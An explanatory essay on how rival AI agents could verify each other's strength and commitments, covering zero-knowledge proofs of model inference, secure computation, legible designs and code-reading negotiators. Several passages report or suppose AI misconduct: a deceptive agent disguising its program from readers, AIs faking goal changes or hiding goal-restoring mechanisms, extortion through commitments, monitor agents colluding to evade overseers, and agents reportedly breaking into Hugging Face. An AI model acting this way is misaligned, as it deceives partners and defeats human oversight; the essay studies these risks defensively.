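Other schemes need much less access. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that outsiders can check afterwards by seeing what the parties did. In its example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each would normally claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making an announcement. Instead, each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They then reveal the papers and do what their agreement prescribes for that combination.

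| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One writes "navy", the other "announcement" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

The agreement improves on every combination, although one country gains nothing in the middle row. Each new payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (The paper gives −5.5 in the last row, but this formula gives −4.) The countries produce these payoffs with lotteries. In the middle row, the country that wrote "navy" has a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole seaway, worth 8 to it and −1 to the other, and a one-third chance of the reverse, so their average payoffs are 5 and 2, respectively.

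Because the formula changes all the payoffs in the same way, neither country has a reason to change what it writes. This assumes that the countries never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other country does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They don't need to read each other's plans or code, but a court or a valuable reputation must make them honour the result. By contrast, in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original scheme, owners give their agents altered goals and must show that the agents pursue them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this requires a high degree of transparency.

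None of these schemes reveals B's strength. If A and B replace a fight with a lottery, they have to agree on the odds. A weak B would ask for the 60% chance that a strong B deserves, so A needs evidence of B's strength before it agrees to those odds.

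## Proving one fact without showing the model

B may be able to prove how strong it is without letting A read its code or weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to build such proofs for any computation, but until recently, proofs for a large language model required far too much computation. In November 2026, Anthropic presented a system that can produce them for a model with 400 billion weights.

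### How a proof about a model works

Suppose B wants to prove that its model gave a certain answer to a question from A. B first publishes a hash of its weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them.

B then rewrites the model's work as equations between whole numbers. If one unit of a network has weights 2 and 3 and receives the inputs 4 and 5, its work becomes 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 5 = 15 and 8 + 15 = 23. Steps that are awkward to write as sums and products, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, become lookups in a table of allowed inputs and outputs. Solberg (2026) estimates in *Sable* that running a model with 32 billion weights on a text of 16,384 tokens produces about 600 billion numbers and 700 billion lookups.

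Proof systems calculate with the remainders left after dividing by a fixed prime, and B could exploit this. If the prime were 101, B could claim that 2 × 60 = 19, because 120 leaves a remainder of 19. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some totals inside a language model can reach half of that. Solberg's system therefore also proves that every number stays small enough for the equations to hold exactly.

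Next, B has to convince A that all the equations hold. A can't go through them one by one without seeing the weights, but a single random test can check a huge number at once. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses such a test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's work. Suppose B claims that multiplying a matrix *X* with *a* rows by a weight matrix *W* with *b* columns gives *Y*. For any number *z*, it should then be true that

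∑<sub>i,j</sub> *z*<sup>*ib*+*j*</sup> *Y*<sub>ij</sub> = ∑<sub>k</sub> (∑<sub>i</sub> *z*<sup>*ib*</sup> *X*<sub>ik</sub>) · (∑<sub>j</sub> *z*<sup>*j*</sup> *W*<sub>kj</sub>)

The two sides match for every *z* if *Y* is right, but for fewer than *ab* values of *z* if any entry of *Y* is wrong. The range of *z* is so large that picking one of those values by chance is practically impossible. For one matrix in Wang's experiments, this check reduces the computation that must be proved from 88 million multiplications to roughly 4 million steps.

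B calculates both sides inside the proof, so A never sees *X* or *W*. B can't pick a convenient *z*, because *z* comes from a hash of values that B has already fixed. To make the proof zero-knowledge, B also uses random numbers to mask the numbers it sends. A then runs a short checking program on the hash, the question, the answer and the proof.

### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) extended this from single answers to whole tests in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. B proves each answer separately, every proof contains the same hash of the weights, and A grades the answers itself.

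This shows A all of B's answers, which A could use to train an imitation of B or to look for subjects B is bad at. To prevent this, South and colleagues describe a further proof, which shows that the first proofs are all valid and share one hash, and reveals only the total number of correct answers. It could reveal even less, such as only whether the total is at least 70.

B has to publish its hash before it sees the questions. Otherwise it could train a model to pass this test and do nothing else. A also has to control the randomness in B's answers. Suppose a strong B gets each question right 80% of the time and a weak B 60% of the time, and the pass mark is 70 out of 100. A strong B then passes about 99% of the time and a weak one about 2.5%, so a strong B is about 40 times as likely to pass, far above the ratio of 2.25 that A needs before it raises its offer. But if a weak B could secretly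 retake the test with new random numbers, it would probably pass within 28 attempts. Solberg's system prevents this by deriving the random numbers partly from a number the client supplies.

South and colleagues' system also needs a one-time set of public random values. Anyone who kept the secret behind those values could break the system, so many people each contribute a part of it. The system is safe if at least one of them destroys their part. If A and B both contributed, neither would have to trust anyone else. Wang's system doesn't need this step.

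### What proofs cost

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with only 250,000 weights. Proving has since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at about six and a half minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. Solberg's Sable handles a model with 32 billion weights on a single chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable in detail.

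| System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one run | 0.7 MB | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

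Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to process the same tokens. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system takes to read the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares other published systems and reports slowdowns of about 10 to 1,000 times.

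Even a 50-fold slowdown may not matter much for a negotiation. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so a test of 1,000 questions of that length would cost about $64 and occupy one chip for 26 hours. Checking one proof takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor.

FlashProve appears to be the only system that has proved a model of this size from start to finish. Wang designed a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but timed only separate parts of it. Proving one matrix multiplication took 57 hours without graphics chips. Developers can also make a model easier to prove. In *TeleSparse*, Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson removed unneeded weights from image-recognition models and narrowed the range of their internal values. This reduced proving time and memory by roughly half to two-thirds and accuracy by about one percentage point.

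FlashProve takes little compute, but it proves a narrower statement. By default, each proof covers only the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, and 1,000 such questions would take one chip about two and a half hours. For longer replies, FlashProve offers only a looser check of each token, and a reply that B has cut short still passes as complete, so B could drop a condition from the end of an acceptance. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops.

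### The proved model and the working model

Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, while these proofs require whole numbers. B therefore proves something about a converted copy of its model, and the copy's predictions don't always match the original's. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same next token highest as the original does at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

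Test scores change less. After Solberg's conversion, two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. A difference that small is acceptable in a proof of strength, but it may matter when predicting whether B will accept 49. B can remove the difference by using the converted copy to negotiate. In Solberg's tests, the converted copy generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version when serving 32 requests at once.

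Song's approach leaves the original model running and proves that randomly chosen parts of its work are correct to within rounding error. The default settings guarantee nothing if less than half of the work is bad, and Song states that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. This may be good enough to stop a company from secretly serving a cheaper model, but it doesn't help A, because changing one word can turn "accept" into "refuse". Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as much work to prove, and a tenth is still too much. Song is the only developer, has tested the fastest version on small models, and has not finished part of the argument that it reveals nothing.

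Song raises another problem for any B that negotiates with its original model and proves things about the copy. When the two disagree, an honest B can't produce a proof. Because that disagreement depends on B's internal calculations, a missing proof leaks information about them. In a negotiation, A might also take the missing proof as a sign of weakness. Song aims for an honest provider to fail less than once in a million replies.

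### Hiding the architecture

A proof can hide every weight and still reveal how many layers a model has and how they connect. These details could help A estimate how much computing power each copy of B needs, or plan an attack on B. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal a model's general type.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) solved this for image-recognition networks in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*. The owner commits to the architecture as well as the weights, then proves that the hidden architecture is valid. On VGG16, a well-known network, proving 64 results together took 30% longer than with the best method that reveals the architecture. There is no equivalent yet for large language models. Song's design publicly fixes a model's rough dimensions and leaves hiding more of the architecture for later.

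The size of a proof can also reveal the architecture. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each main part of a layer, regardless of the part's size. In the same comparison, proofs from the software that South and colleagues used grew to more than 14 megabytes. Even with *NanoZK*, A could count the parts unless B added some empty ones.

### Comparing two secret numbers

Zero-knowledge proofs let one side prove something about its own secret, but buyers and sellers often need an answer that depends on both their secrets. In 1982, the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which is richer without revealing their wealth to each other or to anyone else. A buyer and a seller face the same problem when they want to know whether the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's.

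Locked boxes illustrate how this is possible. Suppose both limits are multiples of 10 between 10 and 100, and the seller won't take less than 30. The seller prepares ten boxes, one for each limit the buyer might have, and puts a note in each. The notes in the boxes for 10 and 20 read "no deal", and the rest read "deal". The buyer, whose limit is 50, opens the box for 50 while the seller looks away, and they burn the others unopened. The buyer reads "deal" and tells the seller.

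In the digital version, the boxes are encrypted messages. A method called *oblivious transfer* lets the buyer decrypt exactly one of them, and the seller can't tell which. Yao later started the field of secure computation by finding a way to do any calculation on two secret inputs, so the numbers can be as precise as the two sides like.

The buyer now knows that the seller's limit is at most 50, and the seller knows that the buyer's is at least 30. Any method that gives them the answer also reveals this. They still have to agree on a price, but they know that an acceptable one exists, which is the same coarse fact that Erdogan and colleagues gave their bargaining agents. For A and B, the answer would always be "deal", since both would lose something by fighting. A would learn more by entering 35 and asking whether B's limit is higher.

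Comparing two numbers this way takes almost no computing power. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have run whole language models with the same methods, but that doing so adds a lot of computation and, when several parties share the work, a lot of communication between them. Maheri and colleagues also say that most such protocols for machine learning are secure only if everyone follows them.

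### Either side can enter a false number

A dishonest seller could put "deal" only in the boxes for 90 and 100. Cryptographers can require the seller to prove that the notes fit some single limit, but they can't make the seller use its real limit.

Both sides have a reason to lie. A buyer with a limit of 50 could enter 35. If the answer is "deal", the buyer knows that the seller would take 35 and can refuse to pay more. If it is "no deal", the buyer can suggest another round and enter 40.

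The two sides could also let the computation set the price, leaving nothing to haggle over. But if it sets the price halfway between their two numbers, each side will exaggerate, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's price-naming game. If the seller values an item at 0.30 and the buyer values it at 0.50, the seller's exaggerated number will be higher than the buyer's, so the computation will correctly report no deal. Both valuations stay secret, but the two sides lose a trade worth 0.20.

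A cleverer formula can't solve this, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already covers an honest broker who hears both values in confidence and applies any rule. Secure computation replaces that broker with mathematics, so the same limit applies.

To get past the limit, each side has to tie its number to something the other can verify. If the seller's lowest acceptable price is what it paid a supplier, the supplier could sign the invoice, and the seller could prove that its number matches the signed one without revealing the number. If the buyer can do the same, for example with a signed offer from another seller, the two can trade at 0.40.

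B's prompt is weaker evidence. B could prove that the number it enters is the limit written in its prompt, but its owner wrote the prompt and could have put 50 there even if B is weak. The proof would be accurate, but the owner would be bluffing. Bluffing would be somewhat risky, because an agent that really refuses 49 may end up in a fight. Still, A would do better to ask for proof of B's strength, which the owner can't change by editing a prompt.

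### Showing strength and hiding the weak point

This kind of proof could help the country with a strong army and a weak point. An AI agent could prove its test score, which would show its strength without giving A any weights to search for flaws.

| What a strong B does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection and fights | 30 | 50 |
| Admits inspectors, accepts 50, and A attacks the weak point | 55 | 35 |
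| Proves only its strength, and A pays 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Proves only its strength after A has promised 60 | 40 | 60 |

Without the proof, strong Bs refuse inspection, so A learns nothing from a refusal. A strong B that can use the proof loses nothing by showing its strength, and gains 10 if A has promised to pay 60. A can then assume that a B that stays silent is weak and offer it 20, and the two sides stop fighting. This is the same unraveling as before, and the $64 price of a proof is unlikely to prevent it, since that amount is trivial in any dispute worth a war.

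But A must also believe that a strong B could have produced a proof. This is currently doubtful for many models because each proof system supports only a few architectures. Until that changes, some strong Bs will stay silent because they can't produce a proof, and A will sometimes fight them by mistake. A proof also can't help when the same fact is both a strength and a weakness, as with the village whose toughest warriors camp furthest up the mountain.

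### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof shows that B's model did well on a test, but not that the test predicts who would win a fight. South and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model to do well on known benchmarks and then honestly prove its high scores. Choosing the questions after B has published its hash prevents B from memorising them, but B could still have trained for that type of question.

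Test results are harder to prove when the model uses tools. If B's model writes a program, the proof has to cover running the program as well as writing it, which South and colleagues expect to be much more difficult. For a realistic trial, such as defending a computer network for a week, B would also have to prove what the network did.

The model that passed the test may not be the one that negotiates. In a comment on the essay *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon imagines an AI that writes a cooperative program, presents it as its own source code, and then cheats the partner who believed it, even though every proof about the program could be valid. Stiennon suggests that secure hardware and audits of chip factories could together solve this problem. In South and colleagues' scheme, a user can challenge any reply, and the provider must then prove that the tested model could have produced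 it. A and B could agree in their contract that an acceptance counts only if it comes with such a proof, though B's forces could still attack without consulting the model.

B's reservation value is harder to prove than its strength, because researchers have no agreed way to compute a reservation value. B can prove that its model refuses an offer of 45 after one particular conversation. To prove that the model would refuse 45 after every possible conversation, B would need a mathematical analysis of the whole network, and *Proof of Collusion* describes the methods for this as underdeveloped.

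A and B could instead agree on a definition of B's limit. For example, they could take the real conversation so far, add an offer of 20, 30, 40 or 50, and run B's committed model on each version eleven times, using random numbers from A. B's limit would be the lowest offer that the model accepts at least six times, and the proof would reveal only that number. This requires 44 runs, which is feasible. But the result would still depend on the model treating the test the same way as the real talks.

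### Small facts add up

Several harmless proofs can together reveal what B wanted to hide. Suppose B proves that it solved exactly 90 of 100 defence tasks. Later, in another dispute, it proves that it solved all 50 in the first half. A can work out that all ten of B's failures were in the second half, and so knows where to attack. South and colleagues give a similar example from facial recognition, where a good overall score can hide much worse results for some groups of people.

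A series of yes-or-no facts narrows down B's limit as quickly as test offers to a copy of B do. B can refuse to answer later questions, but once B has proved that its limit is at least 45, A may take B's silence about 55 as a "no".

Proofs that aren't zero-knowledge also leak the model. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. Nineteen tests of 1,000 questions each would produce that many, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve avoids this leak, but one commitment to the weights can cover at most 688,127 batches.

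Before the first negotiation, B should therefore decide which facts it is willing to reveal. It should also keep count of the facts it reveals across all negotiations, since its opponents may share what they learn. A fixed list of permitted questions is safer than judging each request as it comes.

### Secure hardware or a mediator instead

B has cheaper ways to reveal a single fact, but they require more trust.

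| Method | Whom or what both sides must trust | Who sees the secrets | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Only their owner | Often 40 times or more |
| Secure computation | The mathematics and the software | Only their owners | Tiny for two numbers, very large for a language model |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker | Only their owners, if the hardware holds | A few percent |
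| Mediator | The mediator | The mediator | Only the mediator's own work |

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read encrypted data. B's model could take A's test inside such a server, which would report only whether the model passed. The server could also run the programs that B's model writes, so a test with tools would be no harder to verify. Song objects that this moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and software, and that it works only on certain chips. By contrast, anyone can check a proof on an ordinary computer, even years later. But the proof software could have faults too. Computer-checked mathematics confirms that FlashProve's method is sound, but its developers have only tested the program that carries it out, not proved it correct.

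A mediator can weigh evidence that is hard to turn into equations, such as the quality of a battle plan. But it sees both sides' secrets, and either side may lie to it, as with Myerson and Satterthwaite's broker. If the mediator is an AI with public weights, A and B can both study it beforehand, and a proof can show that its ruling came from the model they agreed on. Sable was built for public weights, but its proofs would expose some of what each side told the mediator in confidence. A and B would need a proof that hides the mediator's input, or they could delete the mediator after running it on secure hardware.

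## Building agents that others can read

B's developer can make inspection easier by designing B so that others can understand it. *Legibility* is the degree to which others can correctly work out an agent's abilities, aims and commitments by inspecting it. Developers can measure legibility and trade it off against other design goals, as they do with speed.

If A and B split equally what they save by not fighting, a strong B gets 60 when A can see its strength, compared with 50 from fighting. B's share equals its percentage chance of winning, so a design that A can read is worthwhile for B only if it lowers B's chance of winning by less than ten points.

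| Design | What A can check | What stays hidden | Main cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short program bargains for B | How the program answers each offer | B's strength | The program may handle surprises badly |
| A file holds B's limit, and code enforces it | The limit and the code | Whether the limit reflects B's strength | A can offer exactly the limit |
| B's model has simpler internals | How the model produces some behaviours | Behaviours nobody has traced | A weaker or more expensive model |
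| A and B build a successor together | The successor's design | Anything either side keeps back | Control over its own resources |

### Measuring legibility

Legibility depends on the reader. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls a strategy legible to a group of readers if their classification of it matches its behaviour. Each player in this game writes a plain-language document explaining when it would share a sum equally with another player and when it would keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the first player does.

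Glass assumes that extra money matters less to a player who already has some, so an amount *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*). With a sum of 60, the value of receiving half, divided by the cost of giving half away, is

ln(31) / (ln(61) − ln(31)) ≈ 5.07

A player therefore loses about five times as much from being misread as hostile by a would-be sharer as from sharing with a player that doesn't deserve it. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with exactly the players that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took everything came last.

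A strategy written in plain language can still work after it is reworded, whereas rewording would defeat the identical-copy program. However, the reader sometimes makes mistakes. The game also removes one of A's main problems because each document is the player's actual strategy, so nobody can write one thing and do another.

### Language models that read and write programs

B could send a short program to bargain in its place, so that A has to understand only the program. An early test of this idea went badly. According to Glass, the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

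Language models have since become good at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) collected 239 programs, each 23 to 278 lines long, that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best. Its predictions were right 88% of the time when the code had uninformative class names and no comments, and 84% when random text also replaced the other names. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 also exceeded 85% on some versions when they reasoned step by step. Programs that chose partly at random were harder to predict.

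If o4-mini's mistakes were equally common in both directions, 88% accuracy would give an *s*/*f* ratio of about 7, well above the 2.25 that A needs. Newer models would probably do better. But the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Before each of ten rounds, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which could also read the opponent's current code while running.

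Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote programs mainly to mislead. They gained little from it and did not substantially outscore their opponents.

One deceptive agent was playing a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. It planned to simulate its opponent's reply to every possible move and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for choosing moves. It also planned to use harmless names and not to mention "simulation" or "look-ahead". The finished program left out the decoy but kept the bland name "score_after" for the function that scored the simulated moves. Another model could probably still follow the logic of a program this short, but a large negotiating program would have far more places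 to hide something.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so readable code doesn't guarantee honesty.

Programs can recognise similar code without advance coordination. In a separate test, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with code like their own, and these programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. But the prompt suggested some crude methods, such as counting how often words for "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the other program. Someone could fool that check by adding the right words to a program that defects.

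### Rewriting a program in response to the other side's

Lin and colleagues have agents exchange code because neural networks can't easily read each other's weights. Even two networks that behave identically can have their weights in different orders.

In this method, o4-mini reads the other player's program and writes one that responds well to it. The new program plays several games, and o4-mini revises it using the results and any error messages. The two players take turns doing this.

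Lin and colleagues tested three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The agents found the best outcome almost immediately, even in a game where a mismatch could make each of them lose 30. They had more trouble with a task in which two agents had to reach food on a grid and pick it up together. Some runs came close to the best known score, but the average varied widely and fell towards the end.

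The players in these tests had nothing to gain by deceiving each other. In A and B's dispute, whichever side writes its program last would have an advantage. If A can rewrite its program after learning that B's program accepts 50, the new version will offer exactly 50. Each side could prevent this by publishing a hash of its finished program before either reads the other's.

### A limit enforced by ordinary code

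A short program may be too rigid for complicated negotiations. B could let a language model negotiate but keep its limit in a separate file, with ordinary code that blocks any acceptance below that limit. A would need to read only the file and that code, then use attestation to confirm that B is using both.

This design also gives B a sharp limit, which removes the risk of war that remains when B's answer to the same offer varies. If B's code accepts every offer of 50 or more, A can offer 50 and be sure B will accept. Code like this would also have stopped GPT-4.1 from selling goods below its own cost.

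As with a limit in a prompt, B's owner could still write 50 in the file of a weak B. Goals are harder to write down than limits. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that AIs may have no explicit statement of their goals to show each other. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans.

### Models with simpler internals

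Developers can also make the model itself easier to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part of the network has few inputs. To find out how a model performs a simple task, the researchers removed connections until only those needed for the task remained, forming a *circuit*. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

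*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, but can't do this for ordinary models.

The main drawback is worse performance. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to understand but worse at its tasks. Making a sparse model larger can improve both, but training it takes much more compute than training an ordinary model. Researchers also struggle to keep sparse models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Large models can have hundreds of billions, so this method is far from working on a B that could win a serious contest.

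B could keep its ordinary model and train a sparse one alongside it, using what *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls bridges to convert the activations of one into those of the other. A could then study the sparse model, but would have to check that the two models behave alike in the dispute, since they might differ in their willingness to fight. It may be more practical to make a single fact easy to read, as Dingeto did by training a small model to be easier to probe.

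### Negotiators in a closed arena

B's main model can stay private if B sends a separate negotiator. In an online discussion, one participant proposed that each side submit a negotiating program to a closed arena, where the programs read each other and only the verdict is reported. Because neither side sees the other's program, submitting one carries little risk. Each side has reason to submit a negotiator that is easy to understand and faithful to its interests. People could use the arena too, even though nobody can inspect their minds.

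DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box holds complete copies of the agents, including any weak points, while the arena needs only a negotiator for each agent. But for A and B to reach a fair verdict, B's negotiator would have to provide evidence of B's strength, such as a zero-knowledge proof of a test score.

Another participant objected that a dishonest AI would send a negotiator that didn't know the AI's real goals. The negotiator would sincerely promise peace in return for large concessions, and the AI would then break the promise. The proposer replied that the arena works only if each side expects the other to respect the verdict, and that creating this expectation is a separate problem. The reply is fair, but it leaves A with the harder problem of enforcing a promise not to attack.

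The two sides must also trust the arena's hardware. A third participant suggested testing it with a program that takes 10 seconds on a particular chip and creates a secret key as it runs. If the correct reply arrives after 10.5 seconds and the fastest known simulation of the chip would take 20 seconds, the program probably ran on the real chip. The test fails if the owner has altered the chip or secretly has a faster simulator.

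### A successor that both sides build

Instead of relying on promises, A and B could hand their resources to a new AI they design together. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they may miss good deals because of secrets. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep everyone working towards the owners' goals. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both.

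*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* describes merging as combining the AIs' *utility functions*, which are numerical measures of how much each values every outcome. If A and B's functions are *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>, their successor could maximise

*w* · *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *U*<sub>B</sub>

The agents would then dispute *w* instead of the prize. A strong B would want a smaller *w* than a weak B could justify, so A would still need evidence of B's strength. The formula also requires both agents to have utility functions they can write down, which present models don't have.

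Both sides can study the successor's design, but each has to know that the other hasn't secretly changed it or held back resources. One way to check the machine that will run the successor is to build ten identical machines, let A choose nine at random to take apart, and use the tenth. If B had rigged one of them, A would miss it only one time in ten. This would not reveal resources that B had hidden elsewhere.

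A merger can also weaken human control. If people can shut down A but not B, the successor can't fully keep both arrangements. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario about rival AI companies in which an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty. One reader told AI Futures Project that the ending is too optimistic in assuming humans would remain in charge.

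### An AI that changes its own goals

An AI might even change its own goals to make others trust it. It would judge the change by the goals it already has. An AI that wants only paperclips might make more of them by coming to want something else, if other agents then treated it better. Without that better treatment, it would expect to make fewer. The change can therefore help only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its goals.

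This could make A's promise to pay 60 for proof of strength believable. If B can see that A has given itself a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs the 10 it would gain by breaking this one, B can safely reveal its strength. A then averages 4 more than it would without inspection, as measured by its original goals.

Once AIs can let others inspect them, those that don't will look suspicious, because others will assume they have something to hide. A good reputation will also count for less, because an agent that breaks a promise could change its goals afterwards and ask others to trust the new version.

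An AI would do better still by only pretending to change, or by hiding a mechanism that later restores its old goals. The AI might not know about the mechanism if an earlier version of itself had planted it. A partner would have to search the AI's code for such mechanisms, which again requires the code to be legible.

Repeated goal changes can also lead an AI to an outcome it would originally have rejected. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips joins one that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. They then meet a more powerful AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both might agree, because under their shared goals the extra thumbtacks could make up for having no paperclips. The first AI could protect itself by refusing any later change that it would have rejected under its original goals. But in a very competitive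 environment, AIs might have to give up nearly all their original goals to remain attractive partners.

### What legibility can cost its owner

If only one side is legible, the other can exploit it, as A does when it runs copies of B and offers exactly B's limit. Even guaranteed honesty can hurt the honest agent. Suppose B defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, in which case B loses 100. An attacker that can't tell which it faces raids the fields, and B loses 10. If everyone knows B can't lie, B will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it loses 50 on average. If B can lie, it loses only 10, because the attacker can't rely on what it says.

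Delay is another drawback. If B's chance of winning falls from 60% to 50% during the six months it spends making itself legible, an equal split gives it 50, no more than it could have got by fighting at the start. B could limit the delay by making only its negotiator legible, but then A would learn nothing about B's strength.

Legibility can also encourage threats by making them more believable. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested in 2008 that an AI might give itself a desire for revenge and show it to opponents to deter attacks. The same technique works for extortion. An agent could make itself hate any outcome that gives it less than $80 of a $100 prize, and the other side would probably give in. If both agents did this, though, neither would get anything.

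A small improvement in legibility can be worse than none. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and a fight would leave A with about 60 and B with 20. A knows that B is weak and normally offers it 30, which equally splits the 20 they save by not fighting. B could bind itself to refuse anything below 38. If A notices, it will offer 38, because it would keep 62 rather than the 60 it expects from a fight. If A doesn't notice, it will offer 30, B will refuse, and the fight will leave B with 20.

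| Chance that A notices the commitment | B's average if it binds itself | Does B bind itself? | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29 | No | 0% |
| 60% | 30.8 | Yes | 40% |
| 90% | 36.2 | Yes | 10% |
| 100% | 38 | Yes | 0% |

B starts making this threat once A's chance of noticing passes 56%, so raising that chance from 50% to 60% causes wars. The example assumes that A keeps offering 30 when it sees no commitment. If A suspected an unseen commitment, it might offer 38 every time, which would avoid war but reward the threat.

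### Agents that read each other to evade oversight

People often rely on AI agents to check one another. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In other systems, one model monitors another's work. Duclaux and colleagues warn that these methods could fail if the agents collude. Suppose each of two agents gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. The legibility that helps A and B keep peace could therefore also help these two agents deceive their overseers.

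Agents have already helped each other against their developers' wishes. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. Some of these agents ended their own runs to get information for others, even though this seemed against their individual interests.

Duclaux and colleagues propose that designers decide what each agent can learn about the others. Their theorem about undetectable deviations suggests how to discourage two monitors from both staying silent. If either could start reporting without changing what the other sees, mutual silence is not a stable outcome in a single encounter. This protection may not last if the monitors work together repeatedly, since each can then respond to what the other did before. Cooperation rose sharply with transparency in their experiments, but they have not proved that it always does. A designer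 should therefore test a restriction on what agents can learn before relying on it.

The right amount of access depends on the agents' relationship. A and B need to read enough of each other to avoid a fight, whereas two agents that monitor the same system should probably learn as little as possible about each other. In both cases, the people responsible for the agents should be able to read whatever the agents can. This is easier with ordinary code than with signals hidden in weights or activations, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators and security teams could audit such code. Auditors would need to be careful, because the deceptive agent in that study planned to disguise its own program.
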